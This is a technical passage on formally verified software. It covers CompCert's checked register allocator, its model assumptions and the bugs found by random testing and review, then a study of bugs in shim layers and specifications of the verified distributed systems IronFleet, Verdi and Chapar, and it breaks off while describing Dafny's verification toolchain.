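Suppose the processor's calling convention puts the two parameters in r0 and r1 and the result in r0. The checker first checks the structure. Every operation on the left must also appear on the right, in the same place, and any extra instruction on the right must be a plain move from one location to another. The allocator supplies a map that pairs the instructions, and the checker verifies the map too.

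Then the checker works backwards through the code and collects equations between variables and locations:

| Point in the code | What must be true there |
|---|---|
| Before the return | p = r0 |
| Before the multiplication | s = r2, d = r1 |
| Before the subtraction | s = r2, a = r0, b = r1 |
| Before the addition | a = r0, b = r1 |

The last line is exactly what the calling convention provides, so the checker accepts the allocation.

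Suppose the allocator had put `s` in r0. Both `s` and `a` would then have to be in r0 before the subtraction. But the addition overwrites r0 with the new value of `s` while `a` keeps its old value, so the checker cannot guarantee the equation for `a`. It rejects the allocation, and compilation stops. Without the check, the function would return 40 instead of 16 for the inputs 5 and 3.

The checker needs both versions of the code and the map between them. It needs little else beyond the calling convention, including which registers keep their values across a function call, and a description of which locations overlap, since on some processors one register is part of another. The check doesn't depend on how the allocator made its choices or on what an operation such as addition computes. The soundness proof assumes nothing about the arithmetic operations except that a move copies its input,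 because any operation that receives the same values in both versions gives the same result.

Correctness is easy to state here because it requires that two pieces of code behave alike. The checker has both in full, and they are written in languages with exact definitions. The same statement of correctness covers every function that anyone will ever compile. Unlike a requirement that an infant stay warm, it doesn't refer to the world outside the compiler.

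No program can decide whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, so the checker handles only the changes that allocators usually make, such as renaming variables, inserting moves and deleting unused operations. Rideau and Leroy proved that the checker never accepts an incorrect allocation, but it can reject a correct one. For example, their original design could reject a correct allocation that recomputed a constant instead of storing it. This is tolerable in a compiler because the developer gets an error message instead of a faulty program.

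On CompCert's test suite, the checker raised no false alarms and caught several mistakes in the untrusted allocator that Rideau and Leroy had written. The checker added 6% to compilation time. It was 350 lines long and took 900 lines of proof, while fully verifying the earlier allocator had taken more than 10,000. CompCert adopted a checked allocator in version 2.0 (2013), and its *Module Allocation* still describes the pass as an "external oracle" with validation afterwards.

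The proof does assume that the allocator always gives the same output for the same input, as any Coq function does. An OCaml function may not, because it can keep a counter or other hidden state between calls, and CompCert's allocator has a few such variables. This would cause harm only if the compiler called the allocator twice on the same input and relied on the answers being equal, which Monniaux and Boulmé think unlikely but could not rule out. Developers of a related version of CompCert have avoided the problem for some of their own untrusted components by declaring in Coq that repeated calls may give different answers, which makes the proofs harder.

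### Memory, arithmetic and other people's code

CompCert models memory as separate blocks, one for each variable and each piece of memory the program allocates. A pointer is a block's name and a position inside that block. Given `int a[3], b[3];`, a program may test whether `a` and `b` are the same address, and the result is false. Testing which comes first is undefined, because the blocks have no order. On a real processor, addresses are plain numbers and blocks sit next to each other in memory.

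CompCert's theorem does not cover what a program does after it writes outside an array, because the source then has undefined behaviour. Monniaux used CompCert to compile a small program that fills a ten-element array but lets the user choose how many elements to write. It printed "normal" when given 9, but when given 12 it overwrote the return address, which records where to continue after the function, and jumped to a function that printed "quack". Attackers take over C programs in much the same way, and compiling with CompCert does not stop them unless someone has also shown that the source stays inside its arrays.

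The block model is also why some of the code is trusted rather than proved. Setting up a stack frame creates a new block in the model, but on the chip it only subtracts from a register. CompCert's assembly language cannot easily express how the two are related, so the developers left the expansion into machine instructions unproved. The theorem may not cover a program that calculates an address as a number and then uses it as a pointer, as seL4 does for page tables.

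In the model, memory never runs out, and so `malloc`, the function that requests memory, never fails. Real programs check for failure:

```
p = malloc(n);
if (p == NULL) stop();
```

Under the model, the second line never has any effect, so an optimisation that deletes it could be added to CompCert and proved correct. On a real machine with full memory, the program would then continue with a useless pointer. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no optimisation in CompCert that does this. A research version called CompCertS removed the assumption, but this required a large extension of the compiler.

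CompCert also assumes that floating-point arithmetic always rounds to the nearest value the machine can represent. If a program calls a library that switches the processor to rounding upwards, computing 1.0/3.0 at run time gives a slightly larger number than the rounded-to-nearest result the compiler may already have stored. Most programs never change the rounding mode, so this assumption is usually harmless, and a reviewer can search for the calls that would break it.

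Calling conventions, the rules by which separately compiled pieces of code pass values to each other, are a more practical concern. CompCert contains its own formal description of where arguments go, which the allocator's checker uses. But nobody has formalised the platforms' official conventions, so there is nothing to prove that description against. For example, when a 32-bit number is passed in a 64-bit register, CompCert may rely on the unused half being zero, while code from another compiler leaves old data there. A function compiled by CompCert could then compute with the wrong value.

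The correctness theorem starts from a program's `main` function and doesn't cover calls into CompCert-compiled code from functions that another compiler produced. CompCert's manual lists known incompatibilities, which people found by comparing documents. Most C programs use libraries that somebody else compiled, so they rely on compatibility between compilers far more often than on the assumptions about `malloc` or rounding.

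Monniaux and Boulmé found that the problems reported in CompCert were all outside its verified parts, mostly in the expansion and printing of instructions. They knew of none caused by the extractor or by the axioms for outside code, although researchers had given those much attention. They recommended testing CompCert's description of assembly language and calling conventions against real platforms. That seems the right priority, because a wrong description of an instruction can affect any program that uses the instruction, while a bug in Coq's kernel matters only if a CompCert proof depends on it.

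### The boundary in current releases

The verified part of CompCert has grown over time. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) listed several C features that the compiler handled by "unproved" expansion after parsing. These included bit-fields, which pack several small values into one word of memory. CompCert's news page records a verified parser in 2014, a verified type checker in 2015 and an account of separate compilation in 2016. Bit-fields moved into the verified part in 2021.

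CompCert's current release is version 3.17, from February 2026. Its manual says that about 90% of the compiler's algorithms have proofs, including all the optimisations, and that the other 10% includes elaboration, assembling and linking. These percentages measure how much of the compiler has been verified, and the remaining risk may be distributed quite differently. *DeCompCert* (2026) describes a verified tool, built on 3.17, that turns assembly code back into C. The tool's theorem also does not cover the printer, assembler and linker.

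The unproved parts of CompCert can matter a great deal in a particular application. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the nuclear company Framatome uses CompCert for systems that shut reactors down. Engineers draw diagrams, a generator turns them into C, and a separate tool checks the C against the diagrams before CompCert compiles it. Framatome avoids CompCert's unproved extensions, but the generated C contains long runs of assignments that copy small structures, mainly where signals enter and leave the calculations. Official CompCert expands those copies with unproved OCaml code.

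In Chamois-CompCert, a separate version of the compiler, Berard and Kreckel added a proved pass that breaks each copy into pieces small enough for single hardware operations, so the trusted code only has to translate the pieces one for one. They could not remove the trusted code entirely, because the memory model has no ordinary byte value for a fragment of a pointer. The routines that copy input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average. Framatome's production tools do not yet include the change.

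Regulators have begun to give CompCert credit for its proof. In March 2026 the project announced that AbsInt, with guidance from Airbus, had qualified the compiler for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. According to the announcement, this was the first time that using a compiler had counted towards the certification of critical avionics software.

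## Bugs found in CompCert by random testing and by review

CompCert's theorem implies that if the compiler translates a well-defined C program wrongly, the fault lies in an unproved stage or in something the proof assumes, such as the description of the processor. It should not lie in the optimisations, where other compilers have many of their bugs. Researchers at the University of Utah tested this prediction by compiling random programs with CompCert, and Monniaux and Boulmé tested it by reviewing the record of CompCert's bug fixes.

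### How Csmith writes its tests

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe Csmith, a 40,000-line program that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. This method, called differential testing, doesn't require knowing the correct output. If the outputs differ for a program that has only one correct output, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, the tester can treat the majority output as probably correct.

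It is hard to generate random test programs that have only one correct output. The 1999 C standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose between options, such as which argument of a function to evaluate first. A program that depends on any of these is useless as a test, because two correct compilers may produce different outputs. But a program that avoids every construct that could lead to such behaviour will be too simple to expose bugs in an optimiser.

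Csmith builds a program from the top down, starting with one function that `main` calls. At each point it picks a kind of statement or expression from a grammar, using probabilities that Yang and colleagues tuned by hand, and fills it in with existing or new variables. It then checks whether the new fragment could have undefined behavior and, if so, discards it and tries again.

Some dangers depend on values that exist only when the program runs, so Csmith writes protection into the program. Arithmetic goes through small wrapper functions that prevent overflow, and where an array index could have any value, the program takes its remainder after division by the array's length. Pointers are harder, because a later line can spoil an earlier one:

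```
int i;
int *p = &i;
while (...) {
  *p = 3;
  ...
  p = 0;
}
```

The line `*p = 3` is safe when Csmith generates it, but the loop's second iteration starts with `p` equal to 0, so the same line then writes through a null pointer. Csmith therefore analyses the whole loop again when it reaches the end of the loop, and deletes code from the end until nothing unsafe is left.

The finished program prints a checksum of its non-pointer global variables. If changing the compiler or optimisation level changes the checksum, there is a compiler bug.

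Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, which they attribute to the variety of internal languages that compilers use. Voting would still have missed a mistake that every compiler in the vote made.

Csmith generated no programs with strings, dynamic memory allocation, floating-point numbers, unions, recursion, function pointers or functions that take a variable number of arguments. It therefore could not find bugs in how a compiler handles these features.

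### The totals

Over three years the group reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of five open-source compilers, five commercial compilers and CompCert. GCC accounted for 79 of the bugs and LLVM, the framework behind Clang, for 202. Every compiler the group tested crashed on some valid program and also had silent wrong-code bugs. A wrong-code bug makes the compiled program behave differently from its source, and it is silent if the compiler gives no warning. Of the 281 bugs in GCC and LLVM, 95 were wrong-code bugs and the rest were crashes.

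Many of the bugs were in the middle end, the stages between parsing and selecting processor instructions, where the compiler optimises the program. In GCC, 49 of the 79 bugs were there.

One of the LLVM bugs shows the kind of error that a proof rules out. A compiler can shorten `(x == c1) || (x < c2)` to `x < c2` if the constant `c1` is less than `c2`, because any `x` equal to `c1` then passes the second test too. LLVM shortened `(x == 0) || (x < -3)` to `x < -3`, which gives the wrong answer when `x` is 0. It first checked that 0 was less than −3, but it compared them as unsigned numbers, and −3 as an unsigned 32-bit number is 4,294,967,293. Anyone trying to prove this optimisation correct would have to show that passing the check means `c1` is less than `c2`, and would fail because the unsigned comparison doesn't guarantee that. Yang and colleagues found that faulty safety checks of this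 sort were the most common cause of wrong code.

### What Csmith found in CompCert

The first silent wrong-code bug that the group found in CompCert came from this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The variable `x` is unsigned, but in C the result of a logical test such as `1 && x` is a signed integer, here 1 if `x` is non-zero and 0 otherwise. The comparison is therefore signed. Since −1 is less than both 0 and 1, the function should return 1 for every `x`. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC produced code that returned 0, the result of an unsigned comparison, in which −1 becomes 4,294,967,295.

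The mistake was in CompCert's unverified front end, so the proved stages faithfully translated a program whose meaning was already wrong. The group found five more bugs like it in the same code.

Two further bugs had a different cause. CompCert sometimes generated an instruction like this one:

```
stwu r1, -44432(r1)
```

One PowerPC instruction that CompCert generated makes room on the stack by moving the stack pointer, r1, down by 44,432 bytes. The real instruction stores the distance as a signed 16-bit number, which cannot go below −32,768. CompCert's model of the PowerPC omitted this limit, so the instruction worked as the proof required and the theorem was true, although no PowerPC chip could execute the result.

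CompCert's developers had left the limit out because they assumed the assembler would catch any number that was too large. It rejected the output, so users got an error message instead of a faulty program. If the assembler had silently kept the lowest 16 bits, the stack pointer would have moved up by 21,104 bytes. The group also found a few crashes, which the theorem does not exclude.

Yang and colleagues then tested the version of CompCert under development in early 2011. They used about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code bugs. It was the only compiler they tested in which they found none. They also didn't find the middle-end bugs that they had found in all the others.

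### How much the silence is worth

A clean result from a random tester is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems, because developers may have already fixed the bugs that the tester can find. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs through successive versions of LLVM. The wrong-code rate fell from 7.5% in version 2.4 to 0.0002% in version 2.8. During that period, the developers fixed dozens of wrong-code bugs that Csmith had found.

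In *claude c compiler* (2026), John Regehr, one of Csmith's makers, examined an unverified C compiler written by the AI model Claude. In earlier tests, it had miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, a newer generator that can work out the right output itself and so needs no second compiler. Regehr had a coding agent fix 11 bugs. After that, about 200,000 programs from each tool exposed no more miscompilations.

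If a compiler fails on a fraction p of random programs, the chance of seeing no failure in 200,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^200,000, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.000015. So one can be fairly confident that the repaired compiler fails on fewer than 1.5 in 100,000 programs of the kind these tools generate, but this bound doesn't apply to other kinds of programs. Regehr has no doubt that the compiler contains more bugs that the tools cannot find.

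Donaldson (2026) argues in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that finding bugs depends as much on how reliable the software already is, including any hardening by earlier fuzzing, as on how clever the fuzzer is. LLVM's optimisers reached a low bug rate after years of bug reports, whereas Csmith never found a wrong-code bug in CompCert's optimisers. That difference seems better evidence for the proof than the six CPU-years of testing.

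### Moving the boundary

Partly in response to the Csmith reports, according to Yang and colleagues, CompCert's main developer brought C's integer promotions and other implicit conversions into the verified part. The signed-comparison bug had come from these rules. CompCert's release history lists further extensions to the proof. In 2010 version 1.8 accepted expressions with side effects in its source language, and in 2012 the developers added proofs for volatile accesses and floating-point arithmetic. The parser, the type checker, separate compilation and bit-fields followed between 2014 and 2021.

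Bringing a feature into the proof removes unproved code, but it requires a model of the feature, which may be wrong. Monniaux and Boulmé describe such a flaw in the treatment of bit-fields. When a program writes to a bit-field inside an uninitialised memory word, the model leaves the whole word "undefined", including the bits just written. If the program reads those bits back, CompCert's reference interpreter stops and wrongly reports undefined behaviour. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no compiler pass that exploits this flaw. But it might be possible to write a pass that replaces the undefined value with an arbitrary number and prove it correct, and the program would then read back a value it never wrote.

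Extending a theorem can also uncover bugs by itself. Kang, Kim and colleagues, in *Lightweight Verification of Separate Compilation*, adapted the proof of CompCert 2.4 so that it covered programs compiled file by file. Until then it had covered only programs compiled as a single unit. They found two bugs on the way. One of them shows up in a program made of two files:

```
// a.c
int x;
extern int* const xptr;
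int main() {
  x = 1;
  *xptr = 0;
  printf("%d\n", x + x);
}

// b.c
extern int x;
int* const xptr = &x;
```

The second file makes `xptr` point to `x`, so writing 0 through `xptr` sets `x` to 0, and the program should print 0. When compiled with CompCert 2.4, it printed 2. While compiling `a.c`, the compiler had no information about what `xptr` pointed to. Its analysis made an assumption about such constants that is safe when the whole program is available, and it kept treating `x` as 1.

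The faulty analysis belonged to an optimisation with a complete machine-checked proof. The proof was correct for single-unit programs, but most C programmers split their code into many files. The release notes for *CompCert 2.5* (NewReleases, 2015) mention a "more prudent" analysis of constants declared without a value. Since version 2.7, the theorem has covered separate compilation.

The other bug was a false axiom. CompCert 2.4 called a helper function to convert a floating-point number to a 64-bit integer. The axiom stated that any function the compiler found under a helper's name would behave correctly. But a program could define its own function with one of those names, `__i64_dtos`, and make it always return 3. CompCert then converted 5.0 to 3. Few real programs would do this, since the C standard reserves names that begin with two underscores.

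### The 2022 review

Monniaux and Boulmé looked at corrections to CompCert and to research variants of it, including one for the KVX processor. None of the corrected bugs was in a proved part. Most were in the expansion and printing of assembly instructions, a few were subtle errors in processor descriptions, and two were in elaboration. The table gives examples.

| Where | What was wrong | Effect |
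|---|---|---|
| Elaboration | In `char t[]={1,2,3,4}, s[sizeof(t)];` the compiler took the second `t` to be a global variable of the same name | `s` had room for 3 characters instead of 4 |
| Printing | Some instructions that multiply and add in one step had their operands in the wrong order | Wrong code, but only in programs that request the instruction explicitly |
| Printing, KVX variant | The printer wrote "and" for "nand" | Wrong code for the rare expression `~(a & b)` |
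| Expansion | A memory copy on 64-bit ARM used offsets that the instructions did not allow | The assembler rejected the code |
| Expansion | A memory copy tested wrongly whether registers coincided | Silent wrong code on four architectures |
| Lists of overwritten registers | Some lists were incomplete | Apparently none at the time |
| Processor model, KVX variant | The model assumed that a special load from an invalid address always returns 0 | Could have justified a wrong optimisation |

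The memory-copy bug affected 32-bit ARM, 64-bit ARM, PowerPC and RISC-V. The unproved code that expands the memory-copy pseudo-instruction into loads and stores needs temporary registers. The registers it may use depend on where the source and destination addresses are, and the test for this was wrong.

A simplified, invented example shows how such a mistake does damage. Suppose the source address is in r5, the destination address is in r11, and the expansion wrongly concludes that r11 is free:

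```
r11 = r5           put the source address in a work register
r10 = load [r11]   read four bytes
store r10, [r11]   write them to the destination
```

The first line overwrites the destination address. The remaining lines then copy the four bytes onto themselves, and the intended destination never changes. Each instruction is valid, so the assembler and linker report no errors. The program goes wrong only when an address is in the wrong register.

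The incomplete register lists did no damage, but they are more troubling for anyone who relies on the proofs, which depend on those lists. On both kinds of ARM and on RISC-V, developers found that some expansions overwrote registers that were safe according to the lists. Monniaux and Boulmé write that this apparently could not lead to wrong code, because CompCert kept no lasting values in those registers.

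They describe an ordinary optimisation that would have changed this. When a program calls a function, many processors put the return address in a special register. A function that calls other functions has to save this address first, because each new call overwrites the register. A function that calls nothing doesn't need to save it, and some compilers leave out the save in that case. CompCert did so only on PowerPC, and only in part.

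Some RISC-V pseudo-instructions used the return-address register as a work register, although the list did not mention it. If a developer had added the optimisation for RISC-V, a function containing one of these pseudo-instructions would have finished its work and then jumped to a meaningless address. The developer could still have proved the optimisation correct, because according to the list the return address was intact. In terms of the bound on total doubt, an assumption was false while the property P still held, and a later change with a valid proof could have made P fail.

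Monniaux and Boulmé suggest splitting each such pseudo-instruction into several, one for each sequence of real instructions it can expand to. Each would have a fixed list of overwritten registers, and proved code would choose between them. The unproved code would then not have to distinguish between cases, and testing each expansion would be easy.

They also say that CompCert's releases have had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. The difference is probably smaller than the raw numbers suggest, since GCC and LLVM are far larger and have far more users to report problems. The location of the bugs is more informative. About 90% of the compiler's algorithms are proved, so if bugs were evenly spread, most would have been in the proved part, but the review found none there.

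The faulty analysis in the bug with two files was written in Coq and had a proof, but CompCert's theorem did not cover the bug at the time. The statement that nobody has found a bug in CompCert's proved parts is therefore true only if "proved parts" means what the theorem covered then, not every source file containing verified code.

### The argument from accident

Critical bugs turn up in Coq about once a year, but none is known to have let a wrong optimisation into CompCert. Monniaux and Boulmé think an honest developer is unlikely to let one in, because that would take several coincidences. While trying to prove a false statement, the developer would have to use the broken feature of Coq in exactly the way that makes the proof go through. The proof would also have to raise no suspicion in anyone who read the source code, and the optimisation would have to pass testing.

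Coq's developers keep a list of critical bugs and grade each by whether somebody could exploit it by accident. One bug made it possible to prove "false" using a data type with more than 255 constructors, which are the alternative forms a value can take. Defining such a type would still be very unlikely to lead to an unnoticed false theorem about a compiler. Coq also has two fast evaluators that have had a number of critical bugs, and CompCert uses one of them directly in a few places.

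The chance of an accident may be somewhat higher than the list of coincidences suggests, because false lemmas get more proof attempts than true ones. An author stuck on a false lemma will try many approaches, often with automatic tools, and stop at the first one that Coq accepts.

CompCert's history shows how false statements get into a verified compiler by accident. Its authors left out the 16-bit limit, wrote too strong an axiom about helper functions, and forgot registers in a list. In each case Coq could work correctly and still give a misleading result, because the error was in the assumptions it was given.

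### Testing up to 2026

Csmith's developers tested CompCert again in 2013. They ran a million random programs through version 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, this time with a lot of inlining, a new optimisation that replaces a function call with the function's body. They found no cases where CompCert generated wrong code, but one program in the first million exposed a wrong-code bug in GCC.

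*A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) reports that intensive testing had still found no bugs in CompCert's verified parts. The testing included Csmith and equivalence modulo inputs (EMI), which takes an existing program, changes code that a given input never reaches, and checks that the output for that input stays the same.

Fuzzing was still finding new bugs in GCC and LLVM after fifteen years. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 from 72 hours of testing, 60 in GCC and 62 in LLVM. These bugs are failures of the compiler itself, such as crashes and failed internal checks, so they can't be compared directly with Csmith's wrong-code bugs. Only 48 came from programs that compile.

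CompCert's developers have continued to fix bugs. The February 2026 release notes in NewReleases' *CompCert 3.17* list a fix to the elaboration of `switch` statements. C requires the compiler to convert each case value to the type of the expression being tested, so an unsigned 32-bit variable holding 4,294,967,295 should match `case -1`. Like the signed-comparison bug in a version from sixteen years earlier, this one involved an integer-conversion rule in unproved front-end code. The notes also mention minor errors in the compile-time evaluation of constant expressions, and unsupported addressing modes on 64-bit ARM.

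The commercial version has had similar fixes. AbsInt's *CompCert Release 25.04* (2025) corrected the printing of names that consist of a dollar sign and digits, which an x86 assembler can read as numbers. It also fixed an internal error that stopped some ARM functions with many floating-point arguments from compiling.

In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to port the proved core of CompCert 3.17 from Coq to Lean, another proof assistant. They then tested the port against the original in the largest recent comparison. The outputs differed in 37 of 22,062 test records, which came from random programs, existing test suites, handwritten cases and replays of old bugs.

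Two of the 37 discrepancies involved programs with undefined behaviour. In the other 35, code compiled by CompCert passed a structure to a function compiled by GCC, and the two compilers used different conventions for passing structures. When the same compiler compiled both the caller and the function, the results from CompCert, its Lean port, GCC and Clang all agreed. So none of the discrepancies violated CompCert's theorem, though the 35 programs did misbehave.

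Wang and colleagues also compared the two versions' internal code after each of nine stages and found it identical for all of the more than 18,800 programs they tried. To check that this test could fail, they deliberately broke passes of the port, and the comparison detected every broken pass at the right stage. However, the comparison stops before register allocation, and the two compilers share CompCert's parser and printer. If the shared printer swapped two operands, both compilers would produce the same wrong output, so their agreement does not check the part of CompCert where most of the bugs have been.

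### Bugs that each method misses

The bugs that random testing can find depend on the programs its generator produces. Csmith's programs had no floating-point numbers, so it could not have found the bug that put the operands of multiply-and-add instructions in the wrong order. Its programs are also self-contained, whereas the `xptr` bug needs two separately compiled files. Compiling random programs did reveal the "nand" bug.

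*Skeletal Program Enumeration for Rigorous Compiler Testing* (2016) describes a different kind of generator, which takes the skeleton of a program and tries essentially every way of filling in the variables. This helped to find more than 200 bugs in GCC and Clang in under six months. The generator covers small variations that a random one may never produce, but only for the skeletons it is given.

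Finding the gaps in the register lists required comparing them with the code. Testing the compiled programs' outputs could not have revealed the gaps, because the programs were correct. The gaps could cause errors only with an optimisation that nobody had written yet.

Reviewing past fixes reveals errors like these, but only those that somebody has already noticed and corrected. CompCert has fewer users than GCC, and a fault in a rarely used instruction may go unreported for years. The record also omits the number of programs compiled without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. A fix to a harmless error in a list counts as much as one that stopped CompCert from silently generating wrong code, unless the reviewer works out the consequences of each bug, as Monniaux and Boulmé did.

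They blame most of the bugs on ordinary causes, such as the tedium of writing a printing case for every instruction and the lack of systematic tests that cover all the cases. A 2026 tool takes this approach with another verified compiler, Axon. According to *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026), checking a verified compiler's output for wrong code can reveal defects only in the compiler's unverified parts. The tool therefore has separate tests for the parser, the description of the assembly language and the printers. It still uses random programs, but to find correct compilations that Axon's own checks reject.

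## Sixteen bugs in three verified distributed systems

CompCert interacts with the outside world mostly by reading and writing files. A distributed system, in which several computers work together over a network, also has to deal with lost messages and machines that crash halfway through writing to disk. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

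Eleven of the bugs were in shim layers, the unverified code that connects verified code to the network, disk or operating system. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools. In slides about the audit, Fonseca and colleagues describe the parts where these bugs occurred as a tiny fraction of the trusted computing base, which is mostly the operating system and the verifier.

### What the three systems prove

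Two of the systems, IronFleet and Verdi, keep copies of the same data on several servers, called replicas, so that the service survives when some of them crash. The replicas must execute the same commands in the same order, and protocols for agreeing on that order are notoriously hard to implement. IronFleet uses MultiPaxos and Verdi uses Raft. Both systems aim for linearizability, which means that clients can treat the group as a single server. Once a client has received an answer to a command, the results of all later commands reflect that command's effect.

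Chapar stores values under names, or keys, and gives a weaker guarantee called causal consistency. If Alice uploads a photo and then posts a message about it, anyone who sees the message can also see the photo.

*IronFleet* proves both safety (the servers never give a wrong answer) and liveness (they eventually answer), down to the bytes of each network packet. *Verdi* leaves liveness for later and models the network as a bag of packets. At each step the network may deliver, duplicate or drop any packet in the bag, and servers may crash and restart. *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol* then completed the Raft proof, which needed 90 invariants and about 50,000 lines.

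As with CompCert, Coq turns Verdi's verified code into OCaml, and a compiler links it with a handwritten shim. Wilcox and colleagues stated that users have to trust the shim, the OCaml runtime and the accuracy of the network model, among other things. Most of the bugs in Verdi therefore violated assumptions that its developers had stated.

### How the search worked

Fonseca and colleagues read each system's code, specification and documentation, worked out what the code assumed about its surroundings, and tried to make those assumptions fail. They wrote a fuzzer that intercepted a server's calls to the operating system. It reordered and duplicated packets, cut disk writes short and returned errors that a real operating system may return. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They also looked for bugs known from unverified systems and searched specifically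 for protocol bugs. The work took more than eight months.

| Place | Bugs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, communication | 5 | Partial reads, unescaped characters, lost or duplicated packets |
| Shim layer, disk | 3 | Incomplete log entries, a snapshot deleted too early |
| Shim layer, resource limits | 3 | Oversized packets, stack overflow |
| Specification | 2 | No ban on executing a request twice |
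| Verification tools | 3 | A crashed prover counted as a success |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang in systems meant to keep a service running. Verdi had eight of the 11 and Chapar three. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code, had none.

### Half a request and two requests in one

Verdi's clients sent requests over TCP, which delivers bytes in order but doesn't mark where one message ends and the next begins. The shim read data from the operating system once and treated the result as a complete request. If a client sent `PUT colour blue` and the server's first read returned only `PUT colo`, the shim failed to decode the fragment and crashed the server. The fix is to buffer data until the whole request has arrived.

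The Raft proof could not have exposed this mistake, because Verdi's model represents a request as a single object that a server has either received in full or not received at all. A developer testing with short requests on a quiet network might never see a split request either.

Another bug let a client put two commands into one request. The server used a newline to separate commands and spaces to separate their parts, but the shim didn't escape these characters when they occurred inside a key. Fonseca and colleagues stored `value1`, `value2` and `value3` under `key1`, `key2` and `key3`. They then asked for the value stored under this key, in which `\n` stands for a newline:

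```
key1 - - \n132201621 216857 GET key2
```

The server treated the text after the newline as a second command and sent two answers. The client relied on getting exactly one answer per request to match them up, so from then on it read answers to earlier commands.

| Client asks for | Server sends | Client reads |
|---|---|---|
| The crafted key | `value1`, `value2` | `value1` |
| `key1` | `value1` | `value2` |
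| `key2` | `value2` | `value1` |
| `key3` | `value3` | `value2` |

The protocol worked correctly, because it only has to make the replicas execute the commands they receive in the same order. But if a website used text from its visitors as keys, a visitor could run their own commands. Escaping the special characters or sending the length of each argument before the argument would fix the bug.

### Unreliable networks and disks

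Chapar's protocol assumes that the network neither loses nor duplicates messages, but its shim sent them over UDP, which can do both. In one test, a client set a key to "NA" and then to "Request". A second client read "Request" and stored "Reply" under another key. When the network delivered a duplicate of the first update, the server applied it again and overwrote "Request" with "NA". A third client could then see the reply but not the request that prompted it, which causal consistency forbids. A lost packet could be worse, because it was never resent and the server held back later updates that depended on it.

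Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as their model requires. That is correct, but the bug matters because their own shim used a network that doesn't behave that way. They suggested several repairs, including adding acknowledgements and replacing UDP.

A third Chapar bug came from an OCaml library function. If a message was too big for a UDP packet, sending failed, but the function left the beginning of the message in a buffer. A later message could combine with this fragment to form a valid packet containing a command that no client had sent. The library's documentation did not mention this behaviour.

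The three disk bugs were in Verdi's recovery code. Each server kept a log of recent events and, after every 1,000, saved a snapshot of its whole state. The shim erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between these steps lost data. During recovery, the shim treated any failure to open the snapshot file as a missing snapshot. A temporary error, such as too many open files, could make the server answer as if the earlier commands had never happened.

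### Running out of stack

In Verdi, a leader coordinates the other replicas. When a replica came back after a crash, the leader sent it a message with the log entries it had missed. After about 200 missed requests, the message was too big for the receiver's buffer, and the receiver crashed. After about 2,500, the message exceeded the limit for a UDP packet, and the leader stopped answering clients. Verdi's developers fixed the buffer and improved the error handling. Fonseca and colleagues then found that a replica more than 500,000 requests behind could crash the leader.

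The cause was a function that Coq had generated from verified code. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
findGtIndex entries i =
  match entries with
  | []      -> []
  | e :: es -> if i < e.eIndex
               then e :: findGtIndex es i
               else []
```

The function collects every log entry numbered above `i`, starting with the newest. Suppose the log runs from entry 10 down to entry 1 and the returning replica has everything up to entry 7. The call for entry 10 can't finish until it has the rest of the list, so it calls the function for entry 9, and that call waits for the one for entry 8. The call for entry 7 returns an empty list, and the waiting calls finish one by one.

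Each waiting call uses part of the stack, a limited area of memory. With half a million missing entries, half a million calls are waiting at once, and the server runs out of stack space.

The returning replica could also crash one leader after another until the whole system was down. In Coq, `findGtIndex` is a mathematical function from lists to lists, and Verdi's proof, like CompCert's theorem, does not cover memory use. A programmer could make this function tail-recursive, but the proof would still not limit the stack that other functions use.

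Fonseca and colleagues classify this as a shim-layer bug because the OCaml runtime ran out of a resource. That is defensible, but the function that failed came from the verified core, so it is more accurate to say that they found no errors in the protocol logic than that they found no failures in verified code. IronFleet's developers had avoided a related problem by proving that every message fits into a UDP packet, although this limited how much data the replicated service could hold.

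### Seven lines removed from IronFleet

A client whose request gets no answer can't detect whether the request or the answer was lost, so it sends the request again. If the request was "add one to the counter" and the servers had already executed it, executing it again would add 2 in total instead of 1. Replicated systems usually make each request take effect exactly once by numbering each client's requests and ignoring numbers they have already handled.

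IronFleet's code checked for duplicate requests, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the check by changing seven lines of the implementation, and the code still passed verification. They also combined IronFleet's specification with that of its example counter and proved that a single request could take the counter to any value.

IronFleet's developers confirmed that the specification did not guarantee exactly-once execution and said they had known this. They did not consider it a bug because linearizability, as they understood it, doesn't include exactly-once execution, and the application running on the servers could filter out duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear.

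"Linearizable" evidently doesn't always mean that a repeated request is executed only once. Verdi's Raft implementation is also called linearizable, but each of its requests carries an identifier, and Woos and colleagues state that Raft executes a request with a given identifier only once. Whichever definition is better, a programmer could have accidentally broken IronFleet's duplicate check without any warning from the verifier.

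The other specification bug was a simple mistake in one of Chapar's example programs. After confirming that Alice's post said "Uploaded", the program should have checked that her photo was there. Instead it checked that the post was not empty, which the first check had already guaranteed.

### How a verifier approved a false program

IronFleet's developers used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny turns the program and its specification into logical formulas and passes them through a tool called Boogie to the Z3 solver. A separate program, NuBuild, runs Dafny on each source file, reads Dafny's printed output, and stops the build if it finds an error there.

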